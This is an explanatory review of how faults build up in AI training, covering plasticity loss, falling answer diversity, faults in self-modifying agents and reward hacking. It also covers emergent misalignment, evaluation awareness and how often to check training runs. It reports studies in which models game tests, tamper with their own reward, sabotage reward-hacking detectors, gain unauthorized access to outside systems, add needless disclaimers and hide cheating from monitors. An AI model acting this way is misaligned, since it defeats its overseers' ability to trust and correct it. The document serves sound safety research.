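Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It resembles a mutation load more closely than forgetting does, because it slows later learning by definition. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained on long sequences of tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. In an example from a 2023 account of this research, accuracy at telling two kinds of photograph apart fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

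Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens each, and then started the cycle again. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

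At first, practice on other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. Later it made them worse. The two smallest models began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The researchers fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of five-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For one billion parameters, the fitted curve gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

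That last figure is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested, though it has some outside support. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer initial training can worsen a model's performance after fine-tuning. According to a summary by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, this happened in one-billion-parameter models trained on more than two trillion tokens, but not consistently in seven-billion-parameter models trained on two trillion. The effect is small so far, and the researchers had to average over neighbouring measurements to find where it began. This is good evidence that plasticity can decline in language models, but it gives little reason to think the decline seriously slows the largest ones.

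The cause of the decline remains uncertain. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse with no such increase in inactive units. Three models trained on all eight languages at once also declined, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline either.

Some of the loss is reversible. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that gradually raising the step size again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn early in training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced large gradients but little useful change in language models that had received too much supervised fine-tuning. Blending these models' parameters with those of the original model, or resetting selected units, restored some of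 their ability to improve. These repairs need extra computation, but much less than training a new model from scratch.

### Falling diversity in reinforcement learning

RLVR makes successful answers more probable, so the model's attempts become more alike. Researchers track this with policy entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token, and the result is an average over many positions. If one token is certain everywhere, H is 0. In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the entropy of an agent trained to search for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

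In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported that performance across many runs rose as entropy fell, approximately following

R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the score and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The score approaches a ceiling of b − a as entropy approaches zero. If the formula applied to the search agent, its fall in entropy would have used up about 65% of the gain available at the start. But the formula describes runs in which nobody intervened to preserve diversity, so the ceiling need not hold for other training methods.

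Reduced diversity limits learning because methods the model no longer tries can't earn a reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that problems also interfere with each other during training, which reduces the number the model can solve. Problems that the model solves early receive most of the reinforcement, and the resulting changes make it less likely to solve some others. This fits the slow fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured.

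*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on the fall in entropy, all of which trainers can adjust: the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates that reuse old answers, and the variety of the training problems.

Simpler remedies often work poorly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites work showing that sampling less likely tokens more often delays the fall in entropy but does not prevent it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding entropy directly can push it too high and make training unstable. It instead combined a more gradual order of training problems with separate treatment of different tokens. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical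 analysis in which low diversity leaves less gradient for further training and worsens final performance.

This process uses up standing variation but doesn't necessarily damage anything the model currently does. An early checkpoint still has the lost variety, but going back to it also gives up the later improvement. There is good evidence that the number of solvable problems falls. The claim that this prevents entirely new abilities from appearing later is mostly an inference, though a reasonable one when those abilities depend on rare attempts.

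### Faults copied through self-modifying agents

Self-modifying agents keep their changes in code, tools, instructions or memories, so one bad update can affect many later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that created insecure tools and then reused them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps as they added experience to memory. Attacks on the agents succeeded more often after the first steps, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

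To see how such faults could add up, suppose each round has a 0.5% chance of breaking any given untested ability, and nothing repairs it. About 61% of these abilities would survive 100 rounds (0.995¹⁰⁰), and fewer than 1% would survive 1,000.

If a test detects 90% of breaks and the system reverses any round in which it finds one, the chance that a break gets through falls to about 0.05%. About 95% of the abilities then survive 100 accepted rounds. But if the agent has 200 such abilities, only about 41% of rounds pass the test. The system reverses the other 59%, including any improvements they contained, so testing limits the accumulated damage but slows progress. Making smaller edits or reversing each edit separately would reduce this slowdown.

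*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in real agents. Safeguards halved the rate at which agents adopted harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5%. The validation test matched results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, close to the coin-toss selection described earlier. The safeguards made the system more cautious but no better at recognizing good updates. Severe losses occurred mostly in a few lines of descent, so average performance could rise while some agents lost important abilities.

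In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can enter the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. This rule resembles selection against lethal mutations. Milder faults can pass, especially in abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, so successful lineages may carry some.

### How far the comparison with mutation load holds

The candidates differ in how well researchers have connected them to slower progress. The last column separates measured effects from inferences about new abilities.

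| What builds up | How later rounds inherit it | How to remove it | Evidence that it slows gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from earlier models | Training data | Keep the original data | Measured as worse models when data are replaced; effect on new abilities inferred |
| Forgetting | Parameters | Train on old tasks again | Loss of old abilities measured; slower gain of new ones mostly inferred |
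| Loss of plasticity | Parameters | Reset units or blend with an older model | Measured directly, with a small effect in language models so far |
| Falling answer diversity | Parameters | Change the training method or restore a checkpoint | Fewer solvable problems measured; effect on later abilities mostly inferred |
| Faults in agents | Code, tools, instructions and memory | Reverse the update, if someone notices the fault | Harmful updates and missed improvements measured; long-term slowing inferred |

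Unlike a random mutation, a training update usually improves the abilities that the current data measure, so it mainly damages abilities those data don't cover. The rate of damage depends on which data trainers include and how much they let the model change. Training therefore has no fixed equivalent of figures such as the number of harmful mutations per genome.

Developers can also restore a version of the model saved before the damage, which an asexual population caught in Muller's ratchet cannot do. This works only if someone detects the fault and has kept a suitable copy. If the fault arose 80 rounds ago, fully restoring the old version also discards 80 rounds of other changes.

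Merging can sometimes avoid that loss. Developers can average the parameters of two related models or move a working tool from one agent to another. This resembles recombination, except that a developer can combine the newest model with its own distant ancestor, while parents in nature have to be alive at the same time. *When RL Fails after SFT* used this kind of blending to restore plasticity. A merge can also weaken abilities that depend on many parameters working together, so developers need to test it like any other update.

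## How quickly do unwanted traits appear under reward?

Many faults that accumulate in self-modifying agents persist because no test detects them, but a reward can also favour a fault directly. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task, as when a program passes its tests without solving the problem. If a cheat earns the same reward as a real solution, training reinforces both.

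Cheating is often easier to learn than solving the problem. A correct program may need ten right steps, while a program that returns the expected answers to a few known tests needs only one. Even a clumsy cheat may earn full reward immediately, whereas a partial solution often earns nothing. The model may also already cheat occasionally. Suppose it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and cheats once in 100. Cheating then becomes common about 100 times sooner, by the p² calculation for RLVR. Once every attempt earns full reward by cheating, all the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the model back toward solving the problem.

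### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can time how quickly an unwanted trait appears by planting a shortcut whose use is easy to count. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Updates until half the stories had it |
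|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at update 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

These are clear cases of amplification, since the model already used every word. In another of the company's experiments, the rewarded word went from almost none of the answers to half of them within about 20 updates.

The data support the claim that rarer hacks take longer, which is weaker than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The three lowest percentages would fit one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. The experiment also tested only words that the model had already produced.

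The intended task also affects how quickly an unwanted trait appears. When the model had to pass every writing check on a list to earn the ordinary reward, which it almost never did, the hidden word appeared in half the answers after 38 updates. When the model got partial credit for seven achievable checks, this took 77 updates. A model that can still improve at the intended task has something to learn besides the unwanted trait.

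Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a more realistic reward, a score from a second language model. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following or health questions and added a bonus to the score when an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They used a separate score, without the bonus, to check whether the answers were improving.

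Reward hacking began between updates 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never began in the other two. In instruction following, the model began favouring certain words at update 116 and praising itself at update 478. Hacking usually began sooner when the feature it exploited had tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 updates, because training on the real task then reinforced that feature too. This pattern is fairly strong, though it rests on only six runs (a rank correlation of about −0.83, calculated from the reported figures). After hacking began, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 updates in all but one run. The exception rewarded a strict format that the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

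Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report the largest set of timings in *SimHack*, from 325 runs of Qwen models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems. They planted a loophole in each environment and defined onset as the first update in which at least half the attempts cheated. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Starting frequency therefore seems to be a useful guide to onset when only the shortcut changes, as in the forest stories, but a poor one across different models and training set-ups.

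Cheating began earlier when models made more attempts per problem, just as a rare mutation appears sooner in a larger population. It also tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped late in training, when honest solutions were rare and competed little with cheating. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay cheating. In real runs, cheating began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and the models also solved slightly more problems honestly before it began.

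Small models in artificial environments sometimes learn to cheat more slowly than this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In supervised experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized exploiting to new problems much more readily than the Qwen models did.

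### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to much broader misbehaviour. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. The model's scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour worsened at about the same time as it learned to cheat. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking, although training had not rewarded sabotage.

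The researchers gave the model both the knowledge and the opportunity to cheat, so the experiment is little help in estimating how long a model would take to discover such cheats alone. The cheating was largely an existing trait that training amplified. The sabotage was a side effect, and it is unclear from the experiment whether training created it or drew out something the model had learned from its original training text. The strongest evidence for a causal link is that the broader misbehaviour did not follow when the researchers prevented the cheating during training.

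Two other remedies worked. One was to make the later safety training more varied. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts had made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The other was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Cheating therefore led to other misbehaviour partly because of what it implied about the model's role, and not simply because the model had practised it.

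Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a larger model, trained on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model attacked systems outside its assigned environment and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of the company's public models. These comparisons are a good control for the effect of the training, but the researchers chose the environments for their faults, so the result does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

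The same report also describes an unplanned case. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back three days to a checkpoint without these habits and changed the environments before continuing. The notes had spread from tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer, so training had extended an existing behaviour to tasks where it did not belong. Anthropic gives the time in days, which cannot be converted into updates.

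### Broad misalignment from narrow examples

Misbehaviour can also spread without any reward. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming or dominating people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

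The controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning on code was itself the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for similarly insecure code for educational purposes.

Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, using very few added parameters. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the internal directions behind the misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The bad behaviour therefore did not simply grow in proportion to the number of examples.

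The broad misalignment is a new trait by the stated test, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. But there is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens something already present. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an otherwise aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The features resembled patterns in web text about villains and domination. Strengthening an existing feature is much like putting the silent citrate gene of *E. coli* behind a working promoter.

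*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Narrow fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment partly by eroding earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole cause, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also found the effect in models without safety training.

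A small amount of data may be enough to bring out a trait if a model already has the parts of it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for study, using about 1,000 examples of reward hacking but only about 20 of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. With one or two examples per update, training took 2,500 to 5,000 updates for reward hacking and 100 to 200 for sycophancy. The researchers chose these durations to get models that reliably showed the traits, so the traits may have appeared sooner.

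The effect may be less robust than the first reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. Superficial differences between the good and bad data accounted for much of the speed with which a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model. When the researchers removed those differences, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

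The same uncertainty applies to fixes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and their colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented misalignment by restricting certain internal features during fine-tuning, but the misalignment returned when training continued beyond one pass through the data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Finding no misalignment on the original eight questions is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked in every context.

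### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose during an experimental stage of training for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This stage used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

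In a March 2026 follow-up for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya give several reasons to think training amplified this trait rather than creating it. The model already showed it in 2% of answers. When asked directly, the model did not get significantly better over the same period at telling test transcripts from real ones, so it seems to have become more likely to bring up testing without getting better at recognizing tests.

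Comparisons within the run also help rule out simpler explanations. On capability tests, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test during training. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain why remarks about grading and oversight became more common, because they increased in one test where reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI found very little successful reward hacking in this stretch of training and no sign of the villain-like personas seen in emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned actions rose in some tests and stayed about the same in others, so more awareness had no consistent effect on behaviour.

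Later safety training reduced reasoning about grading or oversight from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the first test or only stopped writing it down.

The pattern seen in o3 also appears in OLMo-3, an open model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which OLMo-3's evaluation awareness was negligible in pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell when the model trained on human preferences between answers, and rose again under RLVR. Extending the RLVR stage alone roughly doubled it.

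Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether o3 also came to act on what it believed a grader wanted. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. Any difference between the copies showed whose wishes the model followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the model's tendency to favor one over the other stayed close to zero. A general increase in obedience is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

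Some unwanted traits do not grow under reinforcement learning. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic looked for the source of one fault, a tendency to dismiss evidence that those systems were real. The tendency appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it.

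### How often to check a training run

Suppose a trait spreads from 1% of attempts to 50% within 50 updates, which is slower than the rise in the hidden-word experiment. If developers test the model every 500 updates, the chance that a test falls within those 50 is only about 10%. On average, the next test comes 250 updates after the trait reaches 50%. At 256 attempts per update, about the average in Deng and colleagues' runs, that is 64,000 more attempts, most of which may reinforce the trait.

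A test with 300 samples has a 95% chance of catching a trait that appears 1% of the time. If the odds of the trait double about every 7.5 updates, the worst case is that it reaches 1% just after a test.

| Updates between tests | Share of attempts with the trait at the next test, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 500 | Practically all |

Under these assumptions, ten times as many samples per test would reveal the trait only about 25 updates sooner. Testing more often is therefore the better use of effort when a trait grows this fast. Larger samples help more if the trait grows slowly at first, as in the p² calculation. In either case, developers need to measure how often the trait appears before training, because a trait that starts at 2% would immediately set off an alarm set at 1%.

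Reinforcement learning produces hundreds of attempts per update, and an automatic monitor can check them without generating any more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. If an update took five minutes, six updates could happen in those 30 minutes. The monitor's results should not simply become part of the reward, since Deng and colleagues cite evidence that this can teach a model to hide its cheating.

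Some traits don't appear in the training attempts that developers monitor, so developers have to run separate tests on saved checkpoints to find them. Betley's models learned from code but misbehaved in conversation, and o3 mentioned alignment tests only in evaluations outside its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude 4 as the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment exposed several problems.

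Frequent checkpoints are useful even when developers can't run full tests on each one. If they save the model every 10 updates and test it every 500, a bad result leaves 50 checkpoints to search. Testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range finds the change in about six tests, provided the trait stays once it appears. Developers can then correct the reward that caused the change and resume training from the last checkpoint before it.

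Testing more often does not help if the tests never provoke the trait. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severely Claude Mythos 5 would misbehave in the security incidents, because none of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether a system was real or simulated.
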